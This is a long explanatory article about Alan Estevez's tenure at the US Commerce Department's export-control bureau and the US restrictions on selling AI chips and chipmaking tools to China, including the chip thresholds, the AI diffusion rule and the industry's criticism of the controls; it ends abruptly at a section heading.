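# Alan Estevez and the US export controls on AI chips

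## Estevez, his bureau and how export controls work

Alan Estevez is a former American defense official who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, from April 2022 to January 2025. BIS writes and enforces export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. These rules forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. Under Estevez, the bureau cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from many of the machines that make them. It began with a set of rules on October 7, 2022 and ended with a worldwide licensing scheme in his last days in office. Chip companies objected that the rules went too far, while China hawks in Congress said they were too weak.

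### From the Pentagon to Commerce

Estevez came to the job from logistics, and he was neither a lawyer nor a chip engineer. He spent 36 years at the Defense Department. According to his official biography, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Alan F. Estevez*, he was the first career civil servant to serve as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Logistics and Materiel Readiness, who keeps the armed forces supplied. He finished as the department's second-ranking weapons buyer. Covington, the law firm he later joined, says that job covered more than 40,000 staff and $300 billion a year in contracts. In June 2017 he left for the consulting firm Deloitte.

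Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's Commerce Secretary, recruited him over Zoom during the pandemic. Estevez told the story in January 2025 at the Washington think tank CSIS, in a talk with the title *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He said he was comfortable in the private sector and offered her some ideas instead; she said they would stay on the call until he agreed. Ash Carter, a former Secretary of Defense and his mentor, then rang to tell him he was taking the job. (Carter rang the next day in this telling, a week later in one from 2022.)

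At his hearing before the Senate Banking Committee in September 2021, Estevez (2021), in *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez*, said that at the Pentagon he had supplied American forces with better technology than their adversaries had, and that at BIS he would keep critical American technology from those adversaries. When senators asked about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the Trump administration had put on a trade blacklist in 2019, he saw no reason to remove it "unless things change." The committee's senior Republican asked him what that meant. In written answers, Estevez (2021) called Huawei a national security threat, citing its ties to China's military and its theft of intellectual property, and agreed that China's rise was among the greatest challenges to the United States. The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden's nominee for key China export post* reported that he also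 promised to examine whether Huawei's sale of its phone brand Honor was a way around the blacklist.

Republican senators Tom Cotton and Bill Hagerty sent Estevez further questions about the Chinese Communist Party, and Cotton held up the vote until Estevez answered, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick* (2021). Bob Menendez, a Democrat, opposed him over how firearms exports were overseen. The Senate confirmed Estevez on March 31, 2022, as Freifeld (2022) reported for Reuters. Brown (2022), the committee's chairman, noted that with Estevez and his two assistant secretaries in place, BIS had a fully confirmed leadership for the first time since Congress rewrote its governing law in 2018.

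Since May 2025 Estevez has been a senior adviser at Covington, which sells companies advice on the kind of rules he used to write. His public statements since then may reflect the firm's commercial interests.

### Why chips

Training a modern AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands at once. To train a single large model, developers link many thousands of these chips with fast memory and fast connections. Running the finished model takes the same kind of chip, and more of them as the number of users grows. A developer with worse chips can compensate to some extent by using more chips, more electricity and better software, so a shortage makes AI development slower and more expensive but doesn't necessarily stop it. Gregory Allen, who directs an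 AI center at CSIS, told Estevez that the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had named export controls, not money or staff, as his company's biggest challenge. Chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, nearly all of them using some American software or machinery, which lets the US government restrict their sale.

### The legal tools

BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export-control lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) explain in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the bureau's rules typically apply to an item wherever it goes, so they can restrict a sale between two foreign companies entirely outside the United States.

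The basic instrument is the license, which is permission for a controlled export. An American company that wants to ship a controlled chipmaking machine to a factory in China has to apply for one. BIS weighs some applications case by case. Others face a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve them. Under the October 2022 rules, the presumption of denial applied to exports to Chinese-owned plants making advanced chips, while exports to plants in China owned by companies from allied countries got case-by-case review. Estevez explained this three weeks after the rules appeared, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at another Washington think tank. He added that companies rarely apply when they know they will be refused, so the licensing statistics miss much of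 the effect.

The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. Estevez disliked hearing it called a blacklist, because a listed company can still buy things if BIS agrees. When he was a nominee, for example, BIS considered exports to Huawei case by case if the item could support only 4G or older networks, and applied the presumption of denial to items that could support newer ones.

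The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, even if the goods never pass through the United States. For example, if a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC needs a license to make the chip and ship it to China because it uses American tools. BIS had already applied a version of the rule to Huawei. In 2023 it fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for allegedly continuing to sell drives to Huawei after Seagate's only two competitors had stopped because of the rule.

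BIS can also restrict what "US persons" do, even when no American product is involved. Under the October 2022 rules, an American engineer could no longer calibrate a machine on an advanced Chinese production line. Estevez admitted at CNAS that the provision had surprised many people in the industry. He promised guidance on what it covered and said he was not trying to "go after the billing clerk."

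Export controls depend on knowing where goods end up. BIS officers visit foreign buyers to check that a product is still there and being used as the buyer declared. A second rule issued in October 2022 dealt with governments that block these visits. If BIS cannot carry out a check, it can put the buyer on a warning list and, after 60 days, move it to the Entity List. The bureau had one export control officer in Beijing at the time, though Estevez insisted that this person drew on the embassy, the intelligence agencies and allied governments.

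### Who decides

BIS shares decisions on individual licenses with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency committees. BIS then records the result. The audit found that officials in the other departments could not easily see BIS's background reports on foreign buyers, and sometimes recommended denial just to force a dispute, because a dispute brought out the information. Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS acknowledged five of these cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply.

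The chip rules look like White House policy that BIS helped to shape and then had to write and enforce. In October 2022 Estevez said that he had "guidance from the top" to protect American technology, and that nobody had ever told him to balance that against trade. In January 2025 he described Sunday-afternoon phone calls with Raimondo and Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, about the details of a single technical parameter, and wondered aloud whether Sullivan should be doing something else. This is his own recollection, but he seems unlikely to have invented it, since it makes his role smaller.

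### Money, people and old computers

Whether BIS could enforce them was another matter. Estevez (2024), in *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, set out his case that March:

- After inflation, the budget for the bureau's core export-control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010.
- License applications had doubled, from about 20,000 a year in 2012 to over 40,000.
- The bureau had 150 agents, against more than 30 million export transactions a year.
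- Its computer systems for licensing and enforcement dated from 2006 and 2008.

That is one agent for every 200,000 transactions. In the same speech, Estevez said his enforcement chief, Matthew Axelrod, liked to say that Homeland Security Investigations had more agents in Tampa, Florida, than Axelrod had worldwide.

He had sounded more relaxed about staffing in October 2022. When a reporter asked whether such a large rule would need more staff, Estevez replied that any senior official could always use more resources, but that he could use what he had "smartly," with help from the FBI and Homeland Security. He also said he had 200 agents, which is hard to reconcile with the 125 in his written answers of 2021 and the figure of 150 from 2024. His two positions on staffing don't strictly contradict each other, but his 2022 answer did not suggest that the new controls lacked the people to enforce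 them.

GAO's figures, which cover fiscal years 2013 to 2024, partly support the case. They include an office, added in 2022, that polices foreign technology in American supply chains and has little to do with export controls. With that office included, the bureau's funding rose 52 percent after inflation. The licensing arm, however, went from 217 funded positions to 218, while the applications it processed rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or very roughly from 114 per position to 174. "Flat" is misleading for enforcement, which grew from 171 positions to 247. GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016 and could not produce the model behind a staffing estimate it drew up in March 2024, the month of the speech. About 9 percent of its positions were vacant. Such problems make it hard for an agency to persuade appropriators, even when the need is real.

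There was little dispute that the bureau's computers were outdated. In a Georgetown University talk excerpted in WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*, Estevez said he wanted to see BIS "using 21st century tools when I leave." A week before he left, he told CSIS that his staff still had to search by hand to learn which licenses the bureau had granted to a company on the Entity List.

Congress gave him no rescue, and it gave his successor less than the successor asked for. The budget stood at $191 million in fiscal 2024 and again in 2025. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $303 million, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) justified the increase partly by a load of 26 cases and another 19 leads per agent. House appropriators backed the full sum. The Senate committee offered $211 million, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller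 Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported. The two chambers settled on $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee, and President Trump signed the bill in January 2026. For 2027 the bureau asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, a request that the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* summarized. Most of the new money was for enforcement:

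| Fiscal year | Whole bureau | Enforcement arm | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191m | $86m | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303m | $192m | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235m | $122m | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450m | $301m | 669 |

The 2026 and 2027 enforcement figures, apart from the 2026 request, come from Jeffrey Kessler, who now holds Estevez's old job. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee in July that enforcement was "spread too thin" and should be "orders of magnitude larger." He said that during the Biden years penalties were "anemic" and BIS rubber-stamped licenses. As proof he cited a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Starting from 2024 makes his record look better, because the Seagate fine alone brought in $300 million in 2023. On resources, he made the same argument as Estevez, but with bigger numbers.

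Funding has not solved the bureau's staffing problem. Timura and Toussaint put its staff at about 500 in January 2026, compared with about 530 filled positions in late 2024, based on GAO's figures. They describe an exodus of long-serving senior officials and the slowest license processing in more than 30 years.

### The Strike Force

Estevez responded to the shortage of agents mainly by getting help from other agencies. In February 2023, the Commerce and Justice Departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop Russia, China and Iran from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. It brings together BIS agents, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and federal prosecutors in local teams, at first in 14 places and later in 17.

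The Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) lists 14 criminal cases. Seven concern Russia, four China and three Iran, and none is about AI chips. Semiconductors appear only in the Russia cases. In one, prosecutors accused a businessman of sending hundreds of thousands of them to a sanctioned company. Three of the China cases involve employees who allegedly stole trade secrets, including missile-detection blueprints and Apple's source code for autonomous systems. The fourth involves accelerometers, motion sensors with aerospace and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 26 strike force cases by the end of 2024.

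This is partly because the war in Ukraine took up much of the bureau's attention. Another reason, which Estevez gave at CSIS, is that enforcement used to mean stopping a large machine from leaving an American port, whereas many of the goods BIS now protects are small, and many are made abroad and fall under American law only through the foreign direct product rule or an agreement with an ally. Major AI-chip cases followed after he left office. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The bureau's Dallas office had investigated the network with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI.

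## The chip controls on China and Estevez's case for them

Estevez defended the chip controls from the perspective of a former weapons buyer. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, a business magazine, he said that having the best chips was much the same as having better radar.

### The military argument

At CSIS in January 2025, Estevez said AI would improve an army's command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons. He expected the next generation of models to help with cyberattacks and biological development as well. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is more specific. It says China was already using advanced computing for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to track its own citizens. Estevez said China was a sovereign country and could modernize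 its military, but "they just shouldn't be doing it with our stuff."

The controls also affect civilian technology, since the same chips are used to recommend videos and translate menus. At CNAS in October 2022, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to Estevez that the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that security came first and that he had restricted only the top end of the market. He said China could still make all the chips it wanted for airbags and washing machines. That answer is weaker now than it was then, a month before ChatGPT came out, because so much of the economy now uses AI.

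BIS had already tried to keep chips from the Chinese military by restricting sales to specific buyers. In 2015 it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for building supercomputers with American processors, and seven years later it was still tightening the terms for the same university. A listed buyer can order through a company that isn't on the list. Chinese policy also deliberately removes the barriers between civilian and military research, so an exporter often can't tell which it is supplying. Estevez told exporters in March 2024 that a countrywide limit on the technology was "more durable and effective" than company lists and case-by-case reviews. BIS kept the lists as a backstop.

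Estevez considered extending the Entity List to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed companies, but dropped the idea. He told The Wire China that even BIS found it hard to work out who owned what, and that some subsidiaries were harmless customers whose business would help American companies. The Trump administration announced such a rule in 2025.

Estevez never promised that the controls would stop China. He called them "a hurdle, a bump in the path," and compared himself to a man running down an alley and throwing garbage cans behind him. The man still has to keep running, and Estevez meant by this that the United States had to keep innovating. In his view, a control was useful only until China could make something equally good. His aim of delaying China was modest, but it is hard to test. He did not say at CSIS or in the 2026 interview how long a delay would count as success, so almost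 any Chinese lag could qualify.

### What BIS weighed before each rule

Estevez described a checklist for major controls in 2024 and again in 2026. Put together, the two versions come to this:

- What threat is the control meant to address?
- Will it work, "or are we kidding ourselves?"
- Can BIS enforce it?
- What will it do to American industry and technological leadership?
- Will allies join in?
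- How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

Only the 2026 version mentions retaliation by name. By then China had restricted its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Estevez blames Trump's tariffs for those restrictions and sees no link to the chip controls, though he grants that China learned to use chokepoints by watching the United States.

His position on industry changed most. "We do not balance trade with national security," he said at CNAS in October 2022, adding that he would act regardless of the impact. The one limit he accepted was that there is no sense in stopping an American company from selling what everyone else sells. By March 2024 he was warning that controls without allies could undermine American technological leadership. In January 2025 he said he did not want to hit a company so hard that he lost "the innovation space," because losing it was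 also a national security risk.

Estevez still gave no weight to trade for its own sake in this later view, but he now treated a chip company's research budget as a matter of security. This is closer to the law he worked under, the Export Control Reform Act, which treats leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as part of national security, as BIS pointed out in its second chip rule. He also accepted the chip industry's main premise, which left the two sides to argue about how much damage the controls do.

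### October 2022: speed and connections

BIS released the first rule on October 7, 2022, and parts of it took effect that day. BIS later explained that six months' notice would have given Chinese factories time to stock up on machines. It expected the rule to bring in about 1,700 more license applications a year.

The rule set two thresholds and covered only chips that reached both. The first was for speed. A chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied), had to come to 4,800 or more. The second was for the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which had to be 600 gigabytes per second or more. Chips with slow connections spend much of a training run waiting for data from each other.

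The limits on chipmaking tools depended on what a factory made. Estevez said at CNAS that they covered processors at 14 nanometers or below, working memory at 18 nanometers or below, and storage chips with 128 layers or more. The nanometer figures are labels for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers are newer. BIS also restricted parts, so that Chinese toolmakers could not simply copy the machines their customers could no longer buy. The ban on help from American engineers followed the same limits.

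In the same rule, BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List by requiring licenses for more foreign-made goods going to them. The 28 included the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Jingjia Micro and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS added the AI chip designer Cambricon to the list in December 2022, its competitors Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023, and the chip designer Sophgo and the model developer Zhipu in January 2025. Estevez said a listing meant that the company could not be trusted with American technology. He did not expect it to reform a company or put it out of business.

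### October 2023: total performance and density

Nvidia soon had a chip that it could legally sell in China because the rule did not cover it. The A800 was a version of the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, with slower connections. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the connection limit.

In October 2023 BIS dropped that limit. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cited public comments, recent technology and its own analysis. Estevez was blunter at CSIS, where he said "we didn't get the parameter exactly right." He said hardly anyone on his team had made a semiconductor. They learned from new colleagues at the Commerce office that subsidizes American chip factories, and from companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics thought BIS was too close to the companies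 it regulated, but Estevez didn't see how else he could have found out what makes a good AI chip.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), kept the speed limit under the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers also advertise a higher speed for tables with many zeros, because the chip can skip the zeros, but BIS ignores that figure.

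A limit on each chip invites another way around it, which is to sell many small chips that each stay below it. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. For data center chips going to China, the limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | License, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
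| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Together, these limits force unrestricted chips to be either weak or wastefully large. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400, for example, needs an area of about 750 square millimeters to stay below a density of 3.2. That area is close to the most that a lithography machine can print with circuits in one exposure.

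BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries because buyers there might pass chips on to China. By default, it would approve most of these sales, but not those to subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Four Nvidia chips

Nvidia publishes the specifications needed to work out which rule covers each chip. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. Dividing that by its area of 826 square millimeters gives a density of 6.0.

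| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Connections (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not caught | Caught |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not caught | Not caught |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Caught | Caught |

The A800 escaped the first rule only because of its connection speed, and the second rule covered it. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is 32 points below the level at which an exporter would have had to notify BIS, and its density is also just low enough to avoid that requirement. BIS no longer limited connection speed, so Nvidia could make the H20's connections as fast as the H200's. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. The faster memory makes the H20 better at running trained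 models than one would expect from its TPP.

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, Raimondo, Estevez's boss, warned chipmakers that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut line so that China could do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She did not do so with the H20, which Nvidia sold in China throughout 2024. BIS first required a license for it in April 2025, under Trump, who changed course that summer.

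Her frustration is understandable, because engineers can see from a published limit exactly what to build. But the threat amounted to punishing companies for obeying the rule. Estevez had said at CNAS that industry wanted clarity and fairness, and that he intended to provide both.

### December 2024: memory and machines

By 2024 Estevez was also worried about the chips China made for itself. Chinese factories could not buy the newest lithography machines, so they printed each layer in several passes on older ones. TSMC had tried this in the 2010s and then waited for better machines. Estevez explained at CSIS that the method produces many defective chips, so a company that had to make a profit would fail, but a subsidized one could continue.

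BIS responded on December 2, 2024, by expanding its export controls. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. Estevez said that 120 of the companies BIS had listed were Chinese toolmakers trying to copy foreign machines, and that the listing denied them the components they needed.

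The bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese AI chips need it as much as American ones do, and nearly all of it came from two South Korean companies and one American company. The controls covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every type then in production. They did not cover memory already built into a processor like the H20.

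The most aggressive part of the rule concerned foreign chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying equipment made outside the United States, so it wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One of them covers sales to certain companies on the Entity List. Under that rule, BIS presumes that a foreign machine falls under American law if it contains even one chip, because some American tool probably helped to make that chip. Nearly all modern chipmaking machines contain chips. BIS then largely exempted a list of partner countries that could control such machines themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands.

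### The Netherlands and Japan

The Netherlands and Japan matter because the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron are among the few that can sell China the chipmaking tools American companies are barred from selling. The United States imposed its own controls in October 2022 without waiting for the two countries to join. Estevez told CNAS that it did so because the rule was ready and the allies wanted to see that the United States had "skin in the game." He called the move a down payment. The risk of acting alone was small at first, because only American companies made the 11 or so tools that BIS had just restricted, and foreign competitors would have needed time to develop their own.

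The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. That July, Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September, the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print chips through a thin layer of water. ASML had never shipped its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China.

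When The Wire China suggested that the rules had always been harsher for American companies, Estevez disagreed. He thought the negotiations had achieved "close to parity," though American companies were at some disadvantage in places.

Servicing is one of those places. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, and American companies are barred from providing it at advanced Chinese plants, but Dutch and Japanese companies are not. Estevez replied that the allied controls do cover major repairs, that the Chinese can handle routine servicing themselves, and that a company whose technicians visit a plant can monitor its machines. These points are reasonable, but they would apply equally to American companies, which BIS barred from the same work. And if the allied controls nearly matched the American ones, it is hard to see why BIS needed new rules in December 2024 to deal with foreign machines.

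The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment across the board. Estevez is "not a big fan." He says he brought allies around several times by negotiating, and that a blanket rule would give up that bargaining power. At CSIS he had also warned against using the rule on a country that hosts American troops and might come under missile attack for hosting them.

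His own experience partly undercuts this. Some governments, he says, preferred Washington to impose the rule because they could then blame the Americans for their companies' lost sales. The MATCH Act would suit those governments. With the others, the rule was useful to him mainly as a threat: "They knew we could use it."

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced its case against the Nvidia smuggling network, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government got 25 percent. BIS changed its rules in January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 does not. Exporters have to show that American customers will not face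 shortages, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales.

The administration argued that the sales would support American jobs and research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while the best chips stayed out of China's reach. Estevez would not have allowed the sales. "An H200 is multiples better than the line that we had drawn," he told The Wire China. Its TPP is 3.3 times the 2023 license limit and 6.7 times that of the H20. He calls the dependence argument "specious." He says China habitually learns a technology, undercuts the market and then owns it, and that a Chinese model running on American chips is already a Chinese product.

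The two sides also disagree about whether the limit should rise as chips improve. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez about this in October 2022, he answered, "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor." A fixed limit gets stricter every year, because the chips it keeps from China fall further behind what everyone else can buy. The January 2026 rule raised the limit more than fourfold, to a level the newest American chips had already passed. Estevez thinks the limit should depend on what China can make. He said in 2026 that China had not reached parity in advanced chips, and certainly not in the machines that make them, so he would have kept the limit where it was.

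In late February 2026, six weeks after the rule, Nvidia told investors that Washington had licensed small amounts of the H200 for particular Chinese customers. Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue under those licenses and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

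## The AI diffusion rule and the industry's case against the controls

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to buy one through a firm in Malaysia or rent one located there, so BIS kept extending its chip controls to countries other than China. On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS announced the AI diffusion rule, which set license requirements worldwide. Chip and cloud companies strongly criticized the rule, and they never had to comply with it.

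### Earlier steps

The October 2023 chip rule already required a license to ship Nvidia's best chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, so Washington could bargain over how the buyers used them. The test case was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had used equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. G42 agreed to remove the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security terms that both governments had helped to negotiate. BIS then licensed Microsoft to ship chips to the UAE. Microsoft later said that under Biden it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there.

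Estevez told The Wire China that he had not been very worried about chips being diverted from the Gulf to China. He was worried about remote access, in which Chinese companies would rent computing power from chips in the Gulf, which was legal. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

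To find out who was using the chips, BIS proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks went back to an order Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. BIS had not made the rule final when Estevez left.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies in the United States to report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster above a certain speed. They would also have had to describe how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The proposal was based on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, before BIS had finished the rule.

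A third measure, which did take effect, opened BIS's validated end user program to data centers in October 2024 (described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*). An operator that passed a security review could receive chips under one general authorization instead of a separate license for each shipment. The diffusion rule made this program the main route for large data centers in most of the world.

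### How the diffusion rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mostly on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

Eighteen allies were largely exempt, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Austria, were not. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. BIS set a cap for the remaining countries, which numbered about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

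The cap was 790 million units of TPP per country for the three years from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832, so the cap comes to about 49,900 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. The other allowances convert in the same way:

| Allowance in the middle group | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
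| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One verified operator in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Small orders did not count toward the cap. At CSIS, Estevez gave the example of a bank building a server farm for its own calculations. But the cap of 50,000 chips over three years was low for a country that wanted to train large models. Elon Musk's company xAI put twice as many into a single cluster in Memphis in 2024.

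Anyone who wanted to build on that scale had to become a verified operator. A company headquartered outside the embargoed countries could apply country by country for the allowance in the last row of the table. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could instead apply for a single worldwide approval, which let them put up to a quarter of their computing power outside the exempt countries, but no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

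In return, operators accepted conditions on cybersecurity, physical access to the buildings and who could use the chips remotely. The cybersecurity standard was the one US agencies require of cloud providers that handle the agencies' most sensitive unclassified data. Most of the rule had a compliance date 120 days after publication, but operators had a year to meet three of the security conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*.

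The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model consists of. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. BIS required a license to export unpublished weights if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. At a typical efficiency of 40 percent, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform that many. Companies from the exempt countries could mostly receive the weights without a license. The rule did not control published weights, or the unpublished weights of any model weaker than the best published one. At CSIS, Estevez said he was worried that an adversary could steal the weights, or use a model hosted abroad.

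### Lost customers

Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the AI diffusion rule a "200-plus-page regulatory morass, drafted in secret," The National reported. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, had seen a draft and predicted that the rule would be "one of the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry." He estimated that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand that share to the Chinese. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, also warned that the rule would cede strategic markets to competitors.

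This argument is stronger than Glueck's 80 percent figure, for which he gave little support. A country that builds its data centers on Huawei chips also trains its engineers on Huawei's software, so it may not return to American chips when the cap is lifted. A cap can also drive away customers who never reach it, since a government planning a data center for 2028 has to consider whether it will be allowed to buy enough chips to fill it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote that the administration risked alienating partners and strengthening China's position. A source at Nvidia told The National that the rule would cover chips for health care and scientific research that had nothing to do with the most advanced AI.

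Estevez replied that there would be plenty of chips. He said a vetted company in a country with an American agreement could get "a hell of a lot" of them, more than it would need for some time. He also agreed with Gregory Allen, his host at CSIS, who argued that Chinese manufacturers could make so few usable AI chips that the only alternative to American chips was no chips. That was a good answer in January 2025, but by Estevez's own reasoning it won't hold indefinitely, because he expects China to catch up eventually.

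Estevez objected to keeping China dependent on American technology on the grounds that a Chinese model on American chips is "a Chinese stack." That may be right about Alibaba, but it doesn't really fit the diffusion rule. It doesn't apply to a Malaysian hospital that runs an American model on Nvidia chips, which is the kind of customer the companies said they would lose.

### Lost revenue

American chip companies spend about a fifth of their revenue on research, and they argue that every sale lost to the controls therefore weakens the technology the controls are meant to protect. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion when the Trump administration required a license for its H20 chip in April 2025.

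*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors, measures the cost of earlier controls to American suppliers. It compares companies whose Chinese customers were put on a US export blacklist with similar companies that had no such customers. After the announcement, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They dropped Chinese customers that the government had not listed as well, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced their lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

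These are large costs, but the study covers export-control listings of individual companies. It cannot be used to estimate the cost of the chip rules, let alone that of the diffusion rule, which was never enforced. A fall in share prices also reflects what investors feared at the time.

When The Wire China put the revenue argument to Estevez, he quoted Raimondo, "Democracy is good for business." He could have pointed to Nvidia's accounts instead of repeating a slogan. The company's revenue was $27 billion in the fiscal year when the controls began. Three years later it was $216 billion, according to the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Nvidia would surely have earned more with full access to China, but it is hard to believe that it lacked money for research. The revenue argument is more convincing for companies that have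 not had such a boom.

### China's push for self-sufficiency

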